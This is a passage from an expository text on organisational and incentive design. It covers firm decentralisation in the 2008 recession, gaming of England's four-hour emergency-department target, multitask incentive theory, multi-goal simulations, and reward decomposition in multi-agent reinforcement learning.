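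In the two-division model, doubling the variance of local conditions doubles the expected loss under both structures, so the better one stays the same. In a different model, used by Aghion and colleagues, a crisis can favour either structure. Headquarters monitors early results and overrules a plant manager who seems to have made a self-serving choice. Suppose a manager makes such a choice half the time, it costs the firm 10, headquarters detects it with probability 0.6, and monitoring costs 2. Centralisation then gains 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 − 2 = 1. If a crisis raises the cost of a bad choice to 15, the gain rises to 2.5. But if the crisis also makes results harder to interpret, and the probability of detection falls to 0.2, centralisation loses 0.5.

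The researchers used two sources to measure decentralisation. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries and asked how much they could invest without permission and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. Sales figures were available for 1,330 of these firms. The second source was a US Census Bureau survey, which provided a sample of about 8,800 plants.

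To measure how hard the recession hit each firm, Aghion and colleagues compared exports from its industry and country in 2008–09 with those in 2006–07. Where exports fell, sales shrank by 8.2 per cent a year in the more decentralised firms and by 11.8 per cent in the more centralised ones, but there was almost no difference between the two groups elsewhere. The US plants showed a similar pattern, and decentralised plants had a relative advantage of 3.5 percentage points in the industries that were hit. In both samples, the gap had closed after roughly five years.

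Turbulence seems to explain part of the decentralised plants' advantage. Aghion and colleagues measured turbulence by how many products plants had added or dropped, and found that decentralised plants did better where this number had increased most. After they accounted for this, the link between decentralisation and the fall in exports was about a quarter weaker and no longer statistically significant. The benefit came mainly from local control over sales and new products, and less from control over hiring and investment, as we would expect if plant managers were using what they knew about changing demand.

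Firms had chosen their own structures, however, so these comparisons can't show what would have happened if a centralised firm had decentralised in 2008. In the two-division model, firms with well-aligned managers or little need for coordination have more to gain from decentralising, so firms that had already decentralised may have benefited more, on average, than the others would have.

Several checks make it less likely that another difference between the firms explains the result. The advantage did not appear in the same industries before the recession, and it persisted when the researchers controlled for management quality, firm size and employees' education. It also appeared when they compared plants belonging to the same firm, which rules out a purely company-wide cause such as a good chief executive. But none of these checks fully rules out the possibility that headquarters gives the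 most freedom to the plant managers it trusts to handle a crisis.

An experiment or a chance event that changed some firms' structures would provide more convincing evidence. Aghion and colleagues considered using differences in trust between regions, because firms in high-trust regions decentralise more. They decided not to rely on this because trust may also help firms through a recession in other ways.

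Their estimates for whole countries are much weaker. In a 2017 draft, Aghion and colleagues attributed about 15 per cent of the differences in countries' economic growth after the crisis to decentralisation, but the published abstract omits this claim. The figure is an average of very different results. Decentralisation appears to explain 96 per cent of the gap in growth between France and the United States but almost none of the gap for Britain, and leaving out Sweden roughly doubles the average.

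The surveys also measured who could make decisions, not how often anyone revised them. A centralised firm may have rewritten its plans every week during the crisis. The results are therefore evidence about whether headquarters or plants should revise plans, but they provide little evidence about whether a firm should stick to a fixed plan.

### When volatility favours headquarters

In *Coordination and Organization Design*, Dessein, Lo and Minami (2022) used data on individual managers at a large retailer. They found that more volatile local conditions went with more decentralisation only where the need for coordination was low, and with more centralisation where it was high. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, going from low to high uncertainty about demand reduced delegation by roughly 10 per cent when the need for coordination was at the 90th percentile.

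This need not contradict the recession study. A plant that sells its own products to other manufacturers can often change them without affecting the rest of the firm, but a shop department that changes a promotion may disrupt deliveries and staffing elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues tested whether decentralisation helped less in firms with several plants, several industries or other signs of a greater need for coordination. They found little sign that it did, but these are rough measures of how much one plant's decisions affect another's.

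The retailer study shows how the company assigned authority, but not whether its choices raised profits. Executives who believed that headquarters handles volatile, interdependent work better would have produced the same pattern even if they were wrong.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of firms choosing their own structure, because the experimenter assigns it. In *Centralization vs. Decentralization*, participants had to agree on who owned which claims to income in a financial network. All the structures produced poor results without communication. With it, shared authority led to maximum profits, but a single authority did not. The task is quite different from running two divisions, so the result only loosely supports decentralisation in firms.

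Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, tested a closer match, with two divisions whose managers alone knew their needs and could exchange unverifiable messages. Participants communicated almost as well as the theory predicts but used the information badly. Decentralised groups adapted to local needs less well than predicted, and centralised groups coordinated less well, although these are the tasks each structure should do best. When managers are only mildly biased, the model predicts so little difference between the two structures that mistakes like these could easily determine which one does better.

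## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

An emergency department has to treat people quickly, find out what is wrong with them, keep costs down and leave hospital beds free for those who need them. England's government enforced the first of these goals with a single target. From December 2004, every public hospital with an emergency department had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of its emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 per cent in November 2010.

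The target is a crude local constraint. It is the same for every hospital at every hour, whether a patient has a sprained ankle or a suspected stroke. Hospital staff decide how to meet it.

### Fines and clocks

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes how the government enforced the target. At first, hospitals that met it early received extra money for investment. Managers whose hospitals kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. By 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95 per cent in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. (The study converts all sums into dollars.) A hospital with 1,000 patients in a week therefore paid nothing if 50 stayed too long, but about $15,300 if 51 did.

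Departments reorganised their work around the four-hour target. They installed systems that track how long each patient has been there and warn doctors, for example by changing the colour of the screen after three hours. Most also assigned particular staff to monitor the time and tell doctors when a decision was due.

The 95 per cent standard is still in the NHS constitution, but hospitals in England have not met it since 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, published in September 2026. NHS England, which runs the health service, has set lower interim goals, such as 78 per cent for March 2026. Performance has improved gradually since 2022–23, although emergency departments now receive 6.5 million more visits a year than in 2011–12.

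NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) reported a record number of patients seen within four hours. That number can rise while the percentage falls if enough extra patients arrive. In October, more than 2.5 million people attended, the most in any month so far, according to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*. Church (2026) reported for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours that month. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who attended.

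The target itself gives staff no reason to hurry once a patient has passed four hours, because a five-hour stay counts the same as a thirteen-hour one. This may have contributed to the longest waits, but full wards are a more obvious cause. The National Audit Office found that extra staff had not brought a proportionate improvement, and suggested that a shortage of free beds may be limiting progress.

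### Gaming and the spike before four hours

Critics suspected early on that hospitals were gaming the target, as factory managers had gamed Soviet output targets. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), reported that some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during a week when the government measured their waits. They also reported that patients were kept in ambulances outside until the department was confident of dealing with them within four hours. These patients waited just as long, and the ambulances could not answer other calls in the meantime.

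Such reports show that gaming happened, but not how common it was. Hospital records, which give a broader picture, show a large spike in patient departures in the last ten minutes before the four-hour mark. Gruber and colleagues found no such spike in data from a major American hospital.

Staff could produce a spike like this by moving patients sooner or by writing down false times. To look for false times, Gruber and colleagues examined the last digit of every recorded stay. In honest records, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, whereas someone inventing times will probably favour some digits. They concluded that less than 1 per cent of records were likely to be wrong. This test would miss anyone who varied the invented digits, but other evidence also suggests that falsification was not widespread. In 2011–12, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than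 two percentage points, and many of them could have escaped their fines by changing a few more records.

Admissions provide clearer evidence of gaming. A patient who moves to a ward has left the emergency department, so a doctor who is still unsure after three hours and fifty minutes can meet the target by admitting the patient. The share of patients admitted also jumps just before four hours. Gaming does not explain all of that jump, because patients who need longer in the department tend to be sicker.

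### How the spike became a measuring instrument

The government had introduced the target everywhere at once, which left no hospitals for comparison, and there was no systematic data on waits from before 2004. Gruber and colleagues used the spike itself to estimate what would have happened without the target. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to official death records. They proceeded as follows:

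1. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the intervals before 180 minutes and after 400 minutes. Between those points, the curve estimates when patients would have left without the target. They set the upper limit so that the surplus of departures before four hours equalled the shortfall afterwards.
2. They fitted similar curves to the share of patients admitted, and to the share who died, at each length of stay.
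3. They combined two groups: patients who would have left during the fourth hour anyway, and patients whom the target had moved there from later. This produced the rate of admissions or deaths to expect in the fourth hour if the target had changed only when patients left.
4. They subtracted this expected rate from the actual one and attributed the difference to the target.

An invented example shows why the third step matters. Suppose 600 patients would have left in the fourth hour without the target, and 2 per cent of them would have died within 30 days. The target moves another 400 patients into that hour, of whom 4.25 per cent would have died without it. We would therefore expect 12 + 17 = 29 deaths among the 1,000 patients without the target. If only 25 die, the target has prevented 4 deaths, or 14 per cent of those expected. Someone who looked only at the fourth hour would see the death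 rate rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent and wrongly conclude that the target had increased deaths.

### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

The estimates below are for patients the target affected. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) kept the figures of 21 minutes and 14 per cent in the published version of the study.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
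| Time for patients moved from after four hours to before | 59 minutes shorter |
| Tests such as X-rays and scans | 0.1 more per patient (4.6%) |
| Share of patients admitted | 4.6 percentage points higher (12.2%) |
| Cost of treatment over 30 days | About 5% higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points lower (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | 3.1% lower |

The extra admissions look like gaming. They led to no significant increase in procedures or days spent in hospital, so many of these patients seem to have been admitted mainly to meet the four-hour target. The government still paid hospitals for these admissions, which account for most of the extra cost.

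Yet Gruber and colleagues estimate that in 2012–13, 17,800 more patients survived for at least 30 days after their visit because of the target, or about 97 per department. The percentage reduction in deaths is much smaller after a year, largely because many more patients have died of all causes by then. If the benefit lasts exactly one year and causes no later costs, a year of life costs the government $43,000, slightly above the $28,000 to $42,000 that the study gives as Britain's benchmark for worthwhile treatment.

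Gruber and colleagues tested whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions explained the fall in deaths. They first compared 36 groups of diagnoses. Waits and deaths both fell most for the most serious diagnoses, but admissions rose no more for these than for others. They then compared days when the wards were quiet with days when they were crowded. The target led to many more extra admissions on quiet days, but it reduced deaths by about the same amount on both. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits saved lives, though in a summary for the economics website VoxEU the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

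The pattern of illnesses also fits, because the death rate fell most among patients with blood poisoning, strokes and other damage to blood vessels, where early treatment is known to help. Deaths from cancer, which an hour's difference is unlikely to affect, did not fall significantly. A later study of more than five million English patients found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. This is also a correlation, and the patients who waited longest may have differed in other ways.

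A blunt government rule could improve on doctors' judgement, even though only the doctors can see the patient, because the local information that matters most is often missing when a patient arrives. Doctors misdiagnose some strokes and infections at first, and the patient who needs to be seen quickly may not look urgent. A rule that speeds up almost everyone will also speed up those patients. Gruber and colleagues suggest two reasons why doctors did not choose the shorter waits themselves: they may not know how much speed helps certain patients, or they may not fully act in patients' interests. They can't tell from the study which is right.

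### Weak points of the estimate

The estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the patients the target moved forward were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. If doctors tended to hurry the healthier ones, the method would count people who were never in danger as saved. In the invented example, suppose the 400 moved patients would have had a death rate of 3.25 per cent instead of 4.25. The expected number of deaths is then 12 + 13 = 25, which equals the number who died, so the target saved nobody.

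Gruber and colleagues checked this by applying their method to characteristics that a target cannot change. An apparent effect on patients' ages, for example, would have meant that the moved patients were unusual. They found no effect on age, arrival by ambulance or the risk of death predicted from patients' characteristics. They found slightly more women than expected, and a score for past illness that was 4 per cent higher than expected. The second difference would make the target look less beneficial than it was. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose among patients, because at any moment a typical department had three or four patients approaching the limit and about the same number of doctors on duty.

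The method also assumes that the target has no effect on patients who leave within three hours. If doctors neglected these patients to attend to someone who had been there for three hours and fifty minutes, the harm would not appear in the results. Staff do shift their attention towards patients close to the limit. When there were several such patients, new arrivals with a predicted stay of more than three hours waited noticeably longer. But waits did not jump for new arrivals with shorter predicted stays, which supports the assumption.

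If only the patients whose departures were moved forward benefited, their death rate must have fallen by more than 14 per cent, which is a very large effect for an average of 59 minutes less in the department. The effect is more believable if some patients who would have left in time anyway were also treated sooner.

The study estimates what would happen if the government abolished the four-hour limit overnight and hospitals kept the same staff, computers and budgets. It doesn't measure the effect of the staff and equipment that hospitals acquired to meet the target. It also doesn't show that four hours is better than three or five, or that the target works equally well now that most hospitals are far from meeting it.

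### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of incomplete measures that went wrong, first in 1975 and again in an updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995). One American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and judged accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because customers complained when the company paid too little but seldom when it paid too much.

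In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who assessed whether elderly or disabled people could manage their own affairs earned $325 if the person was ruled incapable and $125 otherwise. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a ruling of incapacity. The fees may explain some of the high rate, but people may also have brought mainly clear cases to court. Kerr offers such stories as illustrations and does not measure how often incomplete rewards do harm. He accepts that simple numerical standards can succeed where work is highly predictable.

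Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalised the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a doctor on a fixed salary is happy to work 8 hours and does not mind how they are divided between moving patients along and diagnosing them carefully. The benefit to patients is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, so both are essential. If the hospital asks for 4 hours of each, the doctor has no reason to refuse, and the benefit is 16.

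Now suppose the hospital can measure only the hours the doctor spends moving patients along, and pays a bonus for each hour. The doctor switches all 8 hours to that task, and may work 2 more to earn a larger bonus. The benefit falls to zero, although the doctor is working harder. In this example, the hospital does best by paying no bonus. Real doctors care about their patients and would not go so far, but a strong reward for measured work still draws effort away from unmeasured work.

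The four-hour limit probably gives staff less incentive to rush than a bonus for every minute saved would. A department gains nothing under the target by discharging someone after two hours instead of three, so its staff can spend the extra hour on a diagnosis without penalty.

*Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) summarises Holmström and Milgrom's argument that an incomplete measure does little harm if effort on the measured goal also advances the unmeasured ones. This may be why the target reduced deaths, since getting patients to treatment sooner helped both to meet the target and to save lives. An incomplete measure causes trouble when the goals compete for effort. Holmström and Milgrom then recommend weakening the reward, or dividing the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for weak ones.

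Ethiraj and Levinthal object that such a division is impossible because a single decision often affects several goals. Admitting a patient stops the clock, takes up a bed, costs money and may bring a specialist sooner. A hospital cannot make one doctor responsible for the first effect and another for the rest.

### Why many goals can freeze an organisation

If one measure leaves so much out, a hospital or firm might add others. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite a description of companies with fifty or sixty top-level measures. They used a computer simulation to study what happens when people try to satisfy many goals at once.

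Their simulated organisation has between one and eight goals and makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, divided equally among four departments. Each answer to each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to every goal, so the goals are only weakly correlated. The score on a goal is the average of its 24 contributions, and overall performance is the average score across the goals. Performance starts at about 0.5.

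In each period, one department reverses one of its decisions and looks at the results. It keeps the change only if at least one goal improves and none gets worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran every version for 250 periods and averaged the results over 250 runs.

Performance rose to about 0.66 with one goal and to 0.58 with two, but stayed at the starting level with eight. This is because a change is less likely to improve every goal when there are more of them. If decisions don't affect one another, a change has an even chance of improving any one goal, so it has a 1 in 4 chance of improving both of two goals and a 1 in 256 chance of improving all eight. With eight goals, there is only about a 9 per cent chance that at least one of an organisation's 24 decisions is worth changing.

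In Marengo and colleagues' example of three linked choices, the units got stuck because the value of each choice depended on the others. Here, an organisation gets stuck even if every decision is independent and everyone wants the same things. Ethiraj and Levinthal say in their abstract that interdependence makes the problem worse, but the comparison they report does not show this. Adding 120 links between decisions slightly improved performance with one, two or four goals, apparently by moving organisations out of poor positions. With eight goals, organisations got stuck with or without the links.

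### Leaving some goals out

Ethiraj and Levinthal tried three ways of ending the freeze:

- The whole organisation pursues one goal and ignores the rest.
- Each department pursues a different goal, or two different goals if there are eight.
- The whole organisation pursues one goal at a time, changing every 63 periods if there are four goals and every 32 if there are eight.

All of them improved average performance across the full set of goals, including the ones people were ignoring. They worked about equally well with four goals. With eight, giving departments different goals worked best, because someone was still attending to each goal.

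The figures below follow from the rules of the model when decisions are independent. They show overall performance once no further change is acceptable.

| Number of goals | Reject any change that harms a goal | Pursue one goal only | Weigh all goals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Pursuing one goal out of four raises its score to 0.67 and leaves the other three at about 0.5, for an average of 0.54. Giving each of the four departments its own goal produces the same average in this simple case, but with every goal at 0.54. The second arrangement is better for anyone who cares about the weakest result, as a hospital might.

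Changing goals over time is adaptive, but it undoes some of the earlier work. In the simulations, overall performance dropped sharply when the goal changed after 63 periods, because departments began to reverse decisions that had served the previous goal. Performance improved less when the goal changed every 32 periods, because the slow search had too little time to make much progress on each one. Ethiraj and Levinthal give the example of Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment that concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970 and then on expansion abroad. Komatsu was successful, but the example doesn't show that changing goals in this way was the reason.

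The best remedy also depends on how the goals are related. Pursuing a single goal works best when they tend to rise together, but when they conflict it harms the others, and changing goals over time does better. Giving each department its own goal works less well when the departments' decisions depend heavily on each other, because one department keeps upsetting another's results. The main findings held when Ethiraj and Levinthal varied the number of decisions, departments and links, and when organisations occasionally changed a quarter of their decisions at once.

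### When people can weigh every goal

Durand and co-authors (2025) argue instead that a firm can gain when its members pursue the full set of objectives. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, members who pursue many objectives make no progress because they reject any change that harms even one goal, including a change that greatly improves seven goals and slightly harms the eighth. If members could accept the small loss in exchange for the larger gains, they would reach the figures in the last column of the table, which are higher than those for pursuing a single goal. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that the problem would then be trivial and much of their result would disappear.

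The disagreement is therefore partly about how well people can weigh one goal against another. Ethiraj and Levinthal defend the veto with psychological research showing that people struggle to combine gains and losses in different categories, such as food and entertainment, even when both are sums of money. They also note that simple formulas often beat expert judgement. But if a formula can combine goals better than a person can, an organisation could give its members a formula. A veto on any loss is also stricter than most people's behaviour, since managers often accept a slightly higher cost for a much better product.

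Health services use a rough formula of this kind when they compare the cost of a treatment with the years of life it saves. An official with months to study the evidence can use the formula to decide whether a four-hour limit is worth the extra admissions it causes, and can revise the limit if the evidence changes. A doctor whose patient has been in the department for three hours and fifty minutes has no time for that calculation, and may do better by just following the limit.

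## Local rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent has only its reward to guide it, unlike a doctor working to a four-hour limit, who also knows what a hospital is for. The agent tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high numbers. When several agents work as a team, the designer can give them all the same reward G, which scores the whole team's result. Their interests are then identical, but each agent can learn little from G about its own part, because an agent that blunders while its teammates do well still gets a high reward. Researchers call the problem of working out each agent's contribution credit assignment.

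Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked what private reward each agent should have for the team as a whole to do well. They pointed out that a designer has more freedom than a regulator, because the designer chooses the agents' motives as well as the rules. Such agents have no profits or careers to protect, so the designer doesn't need an auction or similar device to make them honest, and avoids the false reports that troubled Soviet planners and spacecraft managers. But a badly chosen local reward can still lead the agents away from the overall goal.

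### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Wolpert and Tumer's answer was the difference reward. Agent i receives

D = G(everyone) − G(everyone but agent i)

They named it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Agent i is absent from the second term of D, so its action cannot change that term. Any change that agent i makes on its own therefore changes D and G by the same amount, so raising D also raises G.

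Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use a road network to show what can go wrong with other rewards. Six drivers can take either of two routes, each with a narrow stretch and a long stretch. Each driver's cost is 10 times the number of cars on the narrow stretch, plus 50 and the number of cars on the long stretch. With three cars on each route, every driver has a cost of 30 + 53 = 83. Then a new link opens that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip both long ones. The link adds a cost of 10 plus the number of cars on it. The figures below are for the first driver to consider using the link, and G is minus the total cost.

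| Choice | Driver's own cost | Total cost | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the old route | 83 | 498 | −105 |
| Take the new link | 81 | 524 | −131 |

A driver who minimises their own cost takes the link and lowers that cost by 2, but the total cost for all six drivers rises by 26. If all six minimise their own cost, they end up with two cars on each of the three paths, and each driver's cost is 92. The difference reward falls by 26 when the driver takes the link, so six drivers who pursued it would leave the link empty and each driver's cost would stay at 83. Local objectives can therefore undermine the overall goal even when they sum to it, as the drivers' costs do here.

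The shared reward passes the same test, since an agent that raises G also raises its own reward, but it is noisy. Suppose one of an agent's actions raises G by 1 more than another, while 100 teammates each add or subtract 1 at random. The teammates' total has a standard deviation of 10, so the agent would need about 800 trials of each action before the difference was twice its standard error. The difference reward removes the teammates' contributions, so one trial of each action is enough.

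In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.32 bins on average and agents with the shared reward used 7.84. A standard random search used 6.00, so learning from the shared reward was worse than not learning, although the researchers had tuned the random search more carefully.

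### What the difference reward costs

To compute D, the designer must know what G would have been in a situation that never occurred. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues note in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) that this requires either the complete formula for G or a simulator that the designer can reset and rerun. The designer must also choose a default action to put in the missing agent's place. Every default passes the alignment test, but some are easier to learn from. In a second experiment by Wolpert and colleagues, 100 agents each chose three of four music formats. Calculating D as if the agent were absent, as an economist would to measure its marginal contribution, worked much less well than calculating it as if the agent had chosen all four.

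One way to avoid choosing a default is to subtract the average G over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how often it takes them. Castellini and colleagues prove that this reduces the noise in learning and keeps its average direction the same as under the shared reward. When the formula for G is unknown, they train a neural network to predict G. An earlier method, COMA, instead trains a network to predict the team's total future reward, which is harder because that total keeps changing as the agents learn.

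Rewards are harder to calculate over time, because an agent's action affects what the others do later. Wolpert and Tumer avoided simulating what would have happened without that action. They blanked out everything it had affected and recomputed G from the rest, which preserves the proof as long as the list of effects is complete. Their own lists were rough. When they trained routers in a simulated data network, they erased all traffic bound for the same destination. Even so, sending each packet by its own lowest-cost path led to routing costs up to 32 per cent higher than their method did, although the lowest-cost-path routers had better information about traffic.

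### Learning the local scores

A designer can also let the team learn how to divide its reward among the agents. During training, a central program with full information learns to predict the team's future reward from all the agents' actions together. It builds this prediction from local scores, one for each action of each agent, based only on what that agent can observe. The division adapts during training and is fixed afterwards, when the central program is no longer needed and each agent takes the action with its own highest score.

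Agents can each choose their own highest-scoring action if those choices together always make up the team's best joint action. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) ensured this by predicting the team's future reward as the sum of the agents' scores, so any action that raises one agent's score also raises the sum. The networks did much better than agents that learned separately from the team reward, and better than a single learner controlling the whole team.

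A sum of local scores is more restrictive than necessary. Suppose two robots earn 1 for lifting a table together and 0 otherwise. No sum of separate scores fits this reward, but if each robot scores 1 for lifting and 0 for not lifting, the smaller of the two scores does. *QMIX* (2018) therefore allowed any function that never falls when a local score rises. Its mixing network combines the scores using weights that cannot be negative but can change with the state of the whole system.

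### A payoff table that defeats both

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested both methods on a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C once and share the payoff.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

In training, the agents chose at random, with every combination of actions equally likely. An additive split then scores each action by its average payoff, which is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 for A and (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4 for B and C. Both agents therefore avoid A and get 0 instead of 8. Adding their two scores for A and subtracting the overall average of −4.44 gives a predicted joint payoff of −6.22. This is the lowest prediction for any combination, although the true payoff is the highest.

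QMIX fails in this game because it requires each agent to rank its actions the same way whatever its partner does. But here A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B or C. In Son and colleagues' experiment, QMIX predicted about −8 for all five combinations that include A, which is the average of their true payoffs, and about 0 for the rest.

Difference rewards would not help the agents either. If both are choosing B, the first to switch to A lowers G and its own D by 12. The alignment proof covers changes by one agent at a time, but reaching 8 requires both agents to switch at once, as in Marengo and colleagues' example of three linked choices. An agent gains from choosing A only if its partner chooses A more than 3/8 of the time, and under random play the partner chooses A 1/3 of the time.

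The same thing happens in larger problems. Son and colleagues also trained simulated predators that received a reward of 1 when at least two of them caught a prey together and a penalty when one caught it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or more, predators trained by either method learned to run away from the prey.

### Repairs

Son and colleagues fixed the additive split by loosening its requirements. In their method, QTRAN, the sum of the local scores must equal the true value at the agents' preferred actions, but elsewhere it only has to be no lower than the true value. On the payoff table, QTRAN learned scores of 3.84 and 4.16 for A, which add up to 8.00. It estimated the payoff when only agent 1 chooses A at about 6 instead of −12, but this error is harmless because both agents still prefer A.

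The repair needs two extra networks during training, one for the true joint value and one to correct for what the agents can't see. It can also be unstable. With four predators and the heaviest penalty, the basic version never reached a positive reward, though a version with a stricter condition improved. *QTRAN++* (2020) later added two more constraints. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) found that QPLEX, another method with a more elaborate network, fitted this payoff table almost perfectly.

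Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, argue that such methods are often unstable or too complicated, and that removing QMIX's restriction is a simpler fix. The mixing network can then fit any payoff table exactly, but the local scores may still favour the wrong actions. Learning may stop at one of these bad solutions if the agents play at random. Hu and colleagues prove that when agents mostly choose the actions with the highest current local scores, the bad solutions are unstable, so a small disturbance moves learning away from them, while solutions whose scores favour the right actions are stable. On a version of the payoff table with 12 in place of 8, the unrestricted network consistently found the best joint action.

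The proof assumes a single decision with known payoffs and a network flexible enough to fit them. In longer tasks, removing the restriction can add computation. QMIX can find the best joint action at any point in training by taking each agent's highest-valued action, whereas an unrestricted network might have to search every combination, which means 59,049 combinations for ten agents with three actions each. Hu and colleagues also tested a form of learning that avoids this search by using the action the team actually takes next. No repair helps if an agent's right action depends on something only a teammate can see.

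### Subtasks solved well, whole task solved badly

Designers can also divide a task over time, into subgoals that an agent reaches in turn. In Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method, set out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, the programmer draws up a hierarchy of subtasks in advance. In the paper's main example, a taxi on a small grid has to fetch a passenger and then deliver them. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. From one starting position, fetching takes 2 actions and delivering takes 8, so the total reward for the trip is 10.

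MAXQ stores this as two numbers, −2 for fetching and 12 for completing the trip afterwards. Because these are separate, the program can learn to fetch without considering the destination. Both subtasks involve driving to a given place, so the program can learn to drive once and use the skill in both.

A second example shows the drawback. A robot must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. The upper door is 4 moves from the robot and 2 from the goal, while the lower door is 2 moves from the robot and 6 from the goal. If the subtask is only to leave the room as quickly as possible, the robot takes the lower door and needs 8 moves in total instead of 6. This policy is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask is done as well as possible given how the subtasks below it are done, but it is not hierarchically optimal, meaning the best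 of all policies that fit the same hierarchy.

The programmer can fix this by adding −2 to the robot's score for leaving by the upper door and −6 for the lower one. These values act much like prices, since they include the effect on the second subtask in the first subtask's score, but someone has to know them. One earlier procedure guessed the values, solved all the subtasks, updated the guesses from the results and repeated the process, rather as Lange's board would have revised its prices. It reaches the hierarchical optimum, but it isn't always faster than solving the whole task without dividing it. In practice, Dietterich left the programmer to set the values.

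*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the programmer gives a subtask selected facts about the wider task. For example, a robot leaving a room can choose the right door if it knows where it is going next. But it then has to learn to leave the room separately for each destination, so the programmer has to decide which subtasks are worth the extra learning.

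A carelessly defined subtask can lengthen the robot's route or even keep it from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the programmer lets the robot move back towards the first room and counts the second subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it, starts the first subtask again, and repeats this forever, completing every subtask without reaching the goal.

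### How long to keep a local goal

With several agents, the designer also has to decide when they should share information. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, treated this decision as part of the decomposition. Their method computes a revision rule in advance. For every possible state of the whole team, the rule gives each agent a local goal and a number of steps, k. The agents pursue their goals separately for k steps, then incur a penalty to exchange what they know, and the rule gives them new goals and a new k.

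One test problem has two robots trying to meet on a grid where moves sometimes fail. Suppose the robots start 8 squares apart and agree to meet in the middle. One arrives while the other is still 2 squares away, and each move succeeds half the time. If they keep the meeting point, the late robot needs 4 more steps on average. If they move it to the new midpoint, each robot has one square to go, and both arrive after an average of 2.67 steps. Communicating to change the meeting point is worthwhile if the penalty is less than that of 1.33 steps.

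In Goldman and Zilberstein's simulations, robots that revised their meeting point could do better than robots with a fixed one, but they did worse when the designer chose bad times for exchanging information.

In a second problem, one machine makes two types of cereal box and another makes the cereal to fill them, over ten steps. The plant earns 1 for each filled box, and each machine costs 1 per step to run. These are the average net losses over 1,000 runs when both machines are equally reliable.

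| Chance that a machine succeeds | Cost of an exchange | Loss with an exchange at every step | Loss with Goldman and Zilberstein's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 18.0 | 17.8 |
| 20% | 1 | 27.0 | 19.6 |
| 20% | 10 | 117.0 | 17.3 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| 80% | 1 | 21.0 | 17.9 |
| 80% | 10 | 111.0 | 81.8 |

The rule has little or no advantage over constant communication when the cost of an exchange is close to zero, but does clearly better when the cost is high. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because running both machines for ten steps costs only 20, which is the most that machines that never communicated could have lost. Goldman and Zilberstein did not include this option in the comparison, and it would have easily beaten their rule in that row.

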